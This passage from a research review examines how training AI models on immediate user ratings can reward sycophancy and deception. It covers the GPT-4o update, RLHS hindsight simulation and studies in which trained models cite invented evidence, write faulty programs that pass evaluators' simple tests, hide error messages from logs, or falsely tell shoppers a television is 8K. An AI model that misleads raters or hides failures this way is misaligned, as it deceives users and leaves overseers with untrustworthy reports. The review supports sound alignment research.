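The number of sessions mattered more than personalisation for many of the other ratings. In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI with each session (by about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale) and rated it as more competent and useful. They also became more willing to act on its advice. On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to do so than the group without personalisation (*d* = −0.41 with the profile and −0.35 with the memory), but the profile group's willingness then rose faster. A one-day test would have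 overstated people's reluctance to take advice from a personalised AI.

Repeated exposure may not explain all of these increases. The analysis left out people who quit before the fifth session, and those who stayed may have been the people warming to the AI. The topic also changed every day, and some topics may have suited the AI better than others. After the five days, the memory group and the group with no personalisation reported being less comfortable asking other people for advice. This resembles the result from Ibrahim and colleagues, but it is unclear whether the conversations caused it because there was no comparison group that didn't use AI.

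### How the three trials compare

| | Kirk and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four weeks, talking every weekday | Three weeks, 12 conversations | Five days, one conversation a day |
| Comparison | Warm models with cold ones | Sycophantic AI with neutral AI | Two personalised AIs with an unpersonalised one |
| Ratings of the AI over time | Engagement advantage fell from 11 points to 4 | Stayed high, and people felt more understood | Closeness and usefulness rose in every group |
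| Later outcome | Emotional and social health | Satisfaction with social interactions | Regret about sharing information |
| Difference, in standard deviations | 0.00 and 0.04, not significant | 0.20 lower | 0.13 and 0.08 higher, not significant |

The only significant difference in the last row comes from a question about one part of life. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in general mood between their versions, which is consistent with Kirk and colleagues' results and with Luettgau and colleagues' earlier trial of one-off advice. Broad measures of well-being may not be sensitive enough to detect such a specific effect.

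All three trials compare groups to test whether a better-liked kind of AI leaves people better or worse off. So far, it has made little difference in either direction over a few weeks. These group comparisons don't show whether the individuals who liked their AI most on the first day went on to do well or badly.

### Comparisons with no AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of ordinary AI use by blocking 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after getting AI back. That group also saw more people in person. Their satisfaction with their social interactions rose by 0.14 standard deviations more, but this difference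 was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.053). General well-being did not change.

Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. They had chosen to use it for at least 15 minutes a day, and this came with slightly more loneliness, which they may not have noticed. The choice wasn't necessarily a mistake, since they may value the help more than feeling slightly less lonely. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

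Other trials found benefits from adding an AI. In a trial of 486 students, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some a well-being app with a chatbot for six weeks and compared them with others on a waiting list. By the end, students with the app had more positive feelings (*d* = 0.33), and their loneliness had fallen faster. Depression and anxiety did not change. The app encourages people to do things with others, such as complimenting someone, which could explain why the result differs from Zhao's. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because it gives students no reason to expect a benefit.

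A trial with a stronger comparison was less favourable to chatbots. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, but those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

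People can also expect too little from an AI before they use it, even if their first impressions during use are too high. According to *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, users underestimated how much a companion app would ease their loneliness, and the app gave them brief relief each time they used it over a week.

### Choosing the AI again

Trying an AI can change what people choose next, even if they did not want it at first. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them one or the other. After five minutes of conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

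The shift also occurred among people who had wanted to talk to a human. Those who talked to the AI instead did not enjoy it significantly more than similar people enjoyed talking to a human, which looks like wanting the AI more without liking it more. But they were more satisfied with the conversation, and those who did talk to a human received less emotional support than they had expected, so some people may just have learned that a stranger was a poor listener.

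The same paper includes a 28-day study of 981 people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had described the study's design earlier. Daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these studies, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. How intensively people used the app at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. People who were still using it intensively a year later had slightly lower well-being, and this was mostly associated with spending less time with others in person.

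That study was observational, and the later figures for app use and well-being come from the same survey, so unhappy or isolated people may have turned to the app more. Intensity of use is also closer to a measure of wanting than of liking. Even a year of such data cannot show whether the people who enjoyed the app most at the start were better or worse off because of it.

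## What happens when a model is trained to raise the immediate rating?

The trials of repeated use compared models that did not change during the trials. Training on ratings, however, changes the model by selecting for high-scoring answers. This selection enlarges prediction errors, because an answer can score highly by being good or by being overrated.

### How selection enlarges an error

Let *U* again be the user's later satisfaction with an answer, and *e* the error in the reading-time rating *R*:

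$$R = U + e$$

Both *U* and *e* vary among the answers a model might give to one request. Suppose that they are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for *U* and 1.5 for *e*. If a developer keeps the highest-rated of 16 answers, its rating will be about 3.2 points above average. Users gain only 1.0 point of real satisfaction, less than a third of that increase, and the other 2.2 points are error.

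The error may also depend on *U*, for example if raters tend to underrate the answers that would serve them best. The expected change in *U* for each point of *R* is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(U,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)+\mathrm{Cov}(U,e)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)+\mathrm{Var}(e)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(U,e)}$$

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. The denominator is the variance of the ratings, which is positive, so the numerator determines the sign. If the errors are independent of *U*, their covariance with it is zero, and choosing high ratings still raises *U*. Choosing high ratings lowers *U* if Cov(*U*, *e*) is below −Var(*U*). This happens when the error falls by more than one point, on average, for each one-point increase in *U*, so that better answers tend to get lower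 ratings.

With a correlation of −0.8, the covariance is −0.8 × 1 × 1.5 = −1.2. The fraction is then (1 − 1.2) / (1 + 2.25 − 2.4) = −0.2 / 0.85, so each extra point of rating lowers later satisfaction by about 0.24 points.

| Correlation of *U* and *e* | Change in *U* per point of *R* | Rating of the best-rated of 16 | Its later satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.31 | +3.2 | +1.0 |
| −0.5 | +0.14 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
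| −0.67 | 0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.24 | +1.6 | −0.4 |

A developer who looked only at the ratings would see an improvement in every row.

The reversal can occur only if the errors vary more than satisfaction does, because a correlation cannot be below −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derive the same fraction in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, a study of optimising an imperfect measure. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, in which case raising the measure always raises the goal.

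When training is weak, the same condition applies even without a normal distribution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of RLHF that multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(*βR*), where *β* is the strength of the training. For small *β*, the average of any bounded property of the answers changes by about *β* times that property's covariance with *R*. If the property is later satisfaction, the change is about *β*(Var(*U*) + Cov(*U*, *e*)), which has the same sign as the fraction above. Under strong training, a few answers with extremely high ratings can dominate, and the direction of the change may reverse.

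Nobody seems to have measured this covariance for AI answers. By the earlier rough estimate, students in the Harvard physics classes underrated the active class by more than twice its real advantage, which would meet the condition.

In practice, a reward model adds a further error because it only approximates what raters would say. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) isolated this error by using one reward model as a stand-in for human raters and training others on its choices. As optimisation raised the trained models' scores, the stand-in's score rose and then fell. Independent, normally distributed noise could not have caused the fall, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that the errors in such experiments probably depend on answer quality. With human raters, their own mispredictions would add to this error.

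### Raters who see only part of the work

Ratings can also go wrong when people know exactly what each outcome is worth to them but cannot see which one occurred. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In one example, an AI agent installs software by issuing commands, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log.

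Suppose that the installation works half the time. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | 6 | A success message | 6 |
| It failed, with errors shown | −2 | An error message | −2 |
| It failed, with errors hidden | −4 | Nothing | −0.4 |

A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user does not know that anything needs fixing. A rater who sees nothing in the log thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent never tried, which is worth 0, and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, which is worth −4. The rater therefore estimates the value as 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

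An agent that shows errors is worth (6 − 2) / 2 = 2 on average, and the rater's estimates also average 2. An agent that hides them is worth (6 − 4) / 2 = 1, but the estimates average (6 − 0.4) / 2 = 2.8. Training on these ratings would teach the agent to hide errors unless raters thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than half the time.

Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent gets better ratings by making people overestimate its work more. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. They also describe *overjustification*, in which an agent does worse work to stop people underestimating it. A doctoral student does this when they spend a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work and leave no time to plan the next steps.

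Their main theorem compares an agent that is optimal according to the ratings with one that is truly optimal. If neither is optimal by the other's standard, the agent trained on ratings must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the same events always produce the same log. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that took account of the raters' beliefs found it in three.

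The pharmacist is in a similar position if she assumes there are no night shifts because answer A doesn't mention any. She may then rate an answer that leaves out bad news above one that includes it, even if she knows how she would feel about working nights.

### Early evidence of agreeable and convincing answers

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether people reward agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from data Anthropic had collected to train helpful models, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features,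 but people also favoured truthful answers.

The team then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also sometimes chose the agreeing answer. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the pleasure of being told they were right doesn't fully explain their choices.

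Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two kinds decreased when the team used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model affected people's ability to spot its mistakes. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

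Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after training, but the work was correct only slightly more often. They also accepted more mistakes. For one question-answering model, the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct rose from 41% to 65%. The models had learned to cite selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

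In terms of the formula, the ratings rose while correctness, which they were meant to measure, stayed almost level. However, correctness is not the same as the user's satisfaction, and both studies used models that developers have long since replaced.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same problem reached a very large number of people through OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which the company finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had seen that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

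The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The company has evidence that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but not that it generally does.

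This account is plausible, but it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. To do that, OpenAI would have had to train two versions that differed only in that signal and publish the comparison.

The tests before the launch missed the problem. The model did well on automatic evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data.

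The trial with users could hardly have been an independent check, because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which had also helped train the model. If people overrate agreeable answers when they read them, that error raises the model's score in both training and the trial. The expert testers could notice what the numbers did not show because they were judging the model's character as well as whether they liked its answers.

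OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when user data looked good. In its first statement, it also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. OpenAI did not say in either account whether the people who had liked the new version changed their minds. The complaints may have come from other users, so the episode is weak evidence about whether users mispredict their own satisfaction.

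### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studied how a model's agreement affects people who ask it for advice. The researchers first tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than humans did. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

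The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

| Effect of approval instead of disapproval, on 7-point scales | Imagined dispute (first experiment) | Own conflict |
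|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants therefore preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In their letters to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. A warmer or more neutral tone made no significant difference to these judgements. Participants rated a reply more highly when they believed a person had written it, but it did not influence them more.

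The results for imagined disputes are easier to interpret as harm, because a crowd had already judged the behaviour to be wrong. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition. They tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The differences between conditions could therefore come partly from the disapproving replies, which may make people doubt themselves and dislike the reply.

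In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three were instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth kept its default behaviour for comparison. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and about 200 others used one to improve emails they had written.

Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly. If this holds generally, a developer who relies on ratings would have reason to avoid an objective model, but might have little reason to make the default more agreeable. Each version had only about 50 users per task, so the study could have missed modest differences.

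### Why people may prefer an agreeable answer

It is tempting to read all this as evidence that people mispredict their satisfaction. At least two other explanations fit much of it.

Raters may be unable to check the facts. This best explains the results from Wen and colleagues, who paid evaluators more for correct judgements. The evaluators had good reason to reject false answers but failed to recognise them. The crowd-workers in the 2023 study probably had the same difficulty. Shapira and colleagues point out that users who rate answers to their own questions may do even worse, because an answer that repeats a user's misconception looks correct to that user. They conjecture that feedback from the person who wrote the prompt produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters, but they have not tested this.

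Another possibility is that people want agreement and remain glad of it. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want support more than a judgement about who was right. In that case, agreement is part of *U*, and training a model to provide it does raise the user's satisfaction. The friend, who gets no apology and cannot rate the response, may be worse off. This explanation fits Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, who still liked a sycophantic AI after three weeks.

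Some evidence goes against it. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the approving models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many thought they were getting an independent judgement. In Naveed and Fain's study, agreement beyond the default did not make people noticeably more satisfied. People also mention truthfulness most often when researchers ask what they want from AI, although what they say they want may differ from what they enjoy.

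To show that people mispredict their satisfaction, a study would need raters who knew the relevant facts, expected to be satisfied with an answer and later were not. None of the studies in this section tested this. Cheng and colleagues asked about the quality of the reply and willingness to apologise in the same session, so they could not tell whether anyone later regretted losing a friend. Training runs that compare immediate with hindsight ratings come closer, but they also give raters new facts.

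The explanations call for different remedies. More time, or a tool that finds mistakes, would help a rater who cannot check the facts, but not one who misjudges how they will feel. Asking again later could correct that misjudgment. Neither remedy would change the rating of someone who wants agreement and gets it.

### What sycophancy tests show in late 2026

Recent models are still sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (July 2026) reports that every model tested gave people more reasons for their view than against it, and that on average the models also agreed with people and flattered them. Sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. However, making a chatbot more sycophantic than usual did not polarise participants' choices, so a high score on a sycophancy test does not by itself show that a model changes what people do.

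Naveed and Fain found that on a set of questions about language research, GPT-5.4-mini sided with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time with no special instructions and 54.8% of the time when instructed to be objective. When a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model's accuracy was 59.6% without the objective instructions and 81.9% with them. A developer can therefore reduce sycophancy considerably without retraining the model, but users in this study liked the result less.

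Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines SycEval, a widely used test in which a simulated user disputes the model's answer. SycEval changes the timing and strength of the objection together, so it is hard to tell which made a model give way. Whether the user makes an assertion or asks a question can also change the score substantially. *CheatBench* (2026) uses a simpler comparison between a model's estimates of the probability of an event, such as a crewed Mars landing by 2040, with and without a sentence about what the user believes. Any consistent difference must come from that sentence.

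Researchers have also begun to question how much of this sycophancy comes from preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned from sample questions and answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after the later stage of preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

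The effect may depend on the kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models. Even models trained only to continue text shifted towards an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and shifted further if the person was a professor. But when a user objected to their answer without offering a reason, these models mostly kept it, while every version with further training gave way more often.

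These findings are compatible with the selection argument, in which training amplifies tendencies a model already has, wherever they came from. Shapira and colleagues tested the argument on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of these questions, public reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correct ones. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. A test that includes both kinds of question could therefore show little overall change even if training makes the model considerably more sycophantic on some of them.

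Yang and colleagues also found that in all three model families, the answers that people or other models preferred looked more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, judging by the activity they produced inside the trained model. These results may understate the effect of preferences, because the small models learned from sample answers, many of them written by more advanced models that developers had already trained on preferences.

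## Does showing raters the consequences before they rate improve the trained model?

Training on ratings people give when they first read an answer rewards answers that raise their expectations, whether or not those expectations come true. One proposed remedy is to show raters the consequences of an answer before they rate it. But real consequences take time, and letting people act on bad advice to collect ratings could harm them. *RLHS*, a paper by researchers at Princeton University, introduces Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which uses a language model to simulate the consequences instead.

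In the team's experiments, the method produced much more honest shopping assistants than training on immediate ratings. It is less clear whether the method corrects people's mistakes about how satisfied they will be, because the experiments mostly tested whether a chatbot had told customers the truth.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose that a person talks to a chatbot until time *k* and then acts. The *hindsight value* of what follows is the sum of the rewards it brings:

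$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the world at step *t*, *a<sub>t</sub>* is what the person does, and *r* is how much they benefit. *N* is the number of later steps that count, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Nobody knows this sum when the conversation ends, so anyone who gives a rating at that point has to estimate it. Their estimate is the *foresight value*:

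$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

*z* is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and *b* is their resulting belief about the world. *EU*(*s*, *z*) is the average hindsight value if the world is in state *s* and the person acts on *z*. The chatbot's words affect *z* and therefore *b*, so it can get a better rating by making the world seem better than it is.

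Hindsight simulation replaces the person's belief with *P<sub>W</sub>*, the probabilities given by a separate model of the world:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The person's state of mind still matters, because it determines what they do. It no longer affects what they find afterwards.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but the only one on sale is 4K. Buying an 8K television is worth +1 to the customer, buying one without 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says the television is 8K and the customer is 90% sure that this is true, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After an honest answer, the customer buys nothing and gets 0, so training on foresight rewards the lie.

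A simulator that has not read the conversation values the same purchase differently:

| Simulator's probability that the television is 8K | Value of the purchase | Answer that training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (correct) | −1.0 | The honest one |
| 30% | −0.4 | The honest one |
| 60% | +0.2 | The lie |

At 30% the simulator is wrong, but it would be equally wrong whatever the chatbot said, so the chatbot cannot improve its score by making the customer more hopeful about that television. *RLHS* therefore argues that an imperfect simulation can be good enough. The argument depends on keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, because a simulator given the false claim might treat it as true and describe a happy customer.

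The 60% case shows a limit of the argument. A chatbot cannot change how the simulator rates a television, but it can steer customers towards whichever television the simulator overrates, and training would favour answers that do this. So the simulator can be inaccurate, but it still has to rank the choices correctly.

The simulation also has to stop somewhere. If the reward at each step lies between *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub>, stopping after *N* steps changes the estimated difference between two chatbots by at most

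$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between −1 and 1 and a *γ* of 0.9, this limit is 18 for ordinary RLHF (*N* = 0). It falls to 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. The calculation assumes that the rater sees accurate steps. A simulation of somebody's life would probably become less accurate the further ahead it went, so a longer one would not always be better.

### One request for a television

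In one of the team's examples, a shop sells three televisions for $1,021, $1,816 and $1,486. All three are 4K, but the customer sees only the prices and needs 8K. To turn this request into training data, the method compares the service at two shops with different chatbots:

1. **Answer.** The customer asks which televisions are 8K. The first chatbot says that two of them are, including the cheapest. The second says that none are.
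2. **Purchase.** The customer, played by a language model, reasons about the conversation and chooses a television or nothing. It buys the $1,021 set from the first shop and nothing from the second.
3. **Outcome.** A simulator reveals that the new television does not have 8K resolution.
4. **Rating.** The customer says which shop's service was more satisfactory. With immediate feedback, this question would come before the outcome, and the first shop could easily win. Now the second has the advantage.
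5. **Update.** The preferred conversation and the rejected one become a training pair, for use with either DPO or PPO.

The team trained two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, as assistants. A larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customer and gave the ratings. The team collected 11,000 comparisons for each assistant, using 10,000 for training and the rest for validation. They then tested the assistants on 1,200 other shopping scenarios.

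Customers with *partial hindsight* learn only about the item they bought, while those with *oracle hindsight* get all the information about every item. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, where people seldom learn much about what they turned down.

The team scored each purchase on what they called true utility. The score is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the item lacks the required feature and 1 if the item has it. When the customer also wants a low price, a suitable item's score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. Buying an 8K television for $1,860 when the cheapest costs $1,438 therefore scores 0.77. True utility is an objective measure of how well the purchase met the customer's stated needs, not a measure of experienced utility.

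### Higher ratings and worse purchases

During training on immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell. The table shows the final results for Llama 2, with the five-point ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
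| PPO, partial hindsight with a smaller simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 is equivalent to 4.94 out of 5, so these customers were almost perfectly satisfied. But a true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought something without the feature they needed, since only those purchases score below zero.

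The smaller simulator was the assistant's own model, which predicted outcomes less accurately than the 70B model. Its result supports the claim that a simulation can be useful without being very accurate, at least when the outcome is as simple as whether a television is 8K.

The assistants were still not good at their job after hindsight training. The best scored only 0.18, compared with 0 for a customer who never buys anything.

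Partial hindsight also allowed a different kind of deception. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models definitely had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. Partial hindsight would show the customer that the purchased dishwasher had adjustable racks, but not that the cheaper one did too. The true utility was 770 / 950 = 0.81, but a rating based only on the purchased item would have missed the loss.

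### The study with 200 people

The team next tested two versions of Llama 3 on human shoppers. Both were trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. The researchers recruited 200 Americans online and gave each a product requirement in one of ten scenarios.

Participants could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price, and received replies the models had written in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, while those who hadn't bought got no further information. After a second rating, buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it, and the team counted a return as regret.

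| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, participants were about equally satisfied with the two models. Afterwards, they rated the hindsight model more than a point higher. Satisfaction fell only for the other model, so general optimism cannot explain the difference.

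First ratings were also more informative when the chatbot was honest. They correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight model, but not significantly among those who used the other model. The reliability of ratings given at reading time may therefore depend on the model people are rating, and may fall as a model learns to raise its ratings.

The differences in the table are large and statistically significant, but ten scenarios are a small sample of what the models might say. Because the models wrote their replies in advance, the 200 participants are not 200 independent tests of the models. The model trained on immediate feedback gave false information in eight of the ten scenarios, and the hindsight model gave false information in none.

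### Tests outside the shop

Both kinds of training covered only shopping, so the team also checked whether they affected honesty on other subjects. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common misconceptions, hindsight training improved the models' accuracy and training on immediate feedback reduced it.

HaluEval, another test, measures how well a model can tell whether a piece of text contains invented information. The answer is yes or no, so guessing would be right about half the time if the two answers were equally common.

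| Llama 3 8B on HaluEval | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| Summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |

On questions and summaries, most of the gap between the two trained versions is there because training on immediate feedback made the model worse. Hindsight training improved on the original model by only one to four points. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up content in someone else's text, which is a different skill from not making things up itself, so it is weaker evidence about honesty than the shopping results.

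The version of *RLHS* published in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics adds two tasks, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses. The chatbot again describes options from a list of attributes, such as whether a restaurant's pasta is fresh or a course awards a certificate. The paper reports that hindsight simulation substantially improved on ordinary RLHF across the three tasks.

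### False information or mispredicted feelings?

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study by largely the same team, examines the models trained on immediate feedback and gives a simple explanation for the disappointed customers. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements that a speaker makes without caring whether they are true.

The researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest item in each shop, then counted how often it claimed that the item had the feature the customer wanted.

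| What Llama 3 knew about the feature | Claimed the item had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The item had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the items and used the probability it gave each option to measure its beliefs. They concluded that training had mainly made the model less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

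If a chatbot tells people that a television is 8K and they later learn that it is 4K, their satisfaction can fall even if they are perfect at predicting their own feelings. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward false information, but weak evidence that people mispredict their feelings.

The instructions for the simulated customers support the same conclusion. On their five-point scale, a 1 meant that the chatbot had given misleading or incorrect information, among other faults, and a 5 required clear, accurate and very helpful information. A customer following these instructions should lower the rating after learning that the chatbot said something false, regardless of how they feel about the television.

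The study had no third group who saw the correct product details before giving their only rating. If those details alone had lowered the deceptive chatbot's ratings as much as hindsight did, a developer could get the same benefit by supplying them instead of simulating consequences.

The participants didn't live with the outcome either. They were paid $1.10 for about five minutes' work, didn't receive a television, and wanted 8K only because the researchers had told them to. Someone who really bought the 4K set might be annoyed for an evening and then stop noticing. Since people tend to overestimate how long a disappointment will last, a rating given right after the bad news could be a poorer measure of their eventual satisfaction than it seems.

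Hindsight simulation would have this problem even with a perfect simulator, because raters would learn what happens but still have to predict how they would feel about it. Suppose the pharmacist reads a simulation of her first month in the new job, with its hour-long drive and two weeks of nights. She might imagine the first night shift and forget that she would get used to working nights. A vivid description could also make focalism worse by drawing her attention to the job and away from the rest of her month.

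The 70B model stood in for human raters during training. To check whether it was a fair substitute, the team had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios and compared the majority's choice of shop with the model's. The two agreed in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. The ten agreements are encouraging, but a true agreement rate of 74% would still produce ten out of ten about 5% of the time. Using the majority's choice also hides disagreement between individuals. Agreement should be easier to reach on whether a shop served a customer well than on whether a month in a new job was good, so the check is weak evidence about simulated ratings of personal advice.

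### Blaming good advice for bad luck

Showing raters an outcome can also introduce *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result provides no evidence of how good the decision was.

Outcomes are often good evidence about advice, because a rater who does not know what an adviser knew has reason to suspect bad advice when the result is bad. The shoppers were right to blame a chatbot that had the product details and misreported them. But if a chatbot truthfully said that the resolution was not specified, and they took the risk and were unlucky, blaming it would have been a mistake.

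To isolate outcome bias, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) gave people all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In the first experiment, 20 students rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions from −3 to 3. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

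Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

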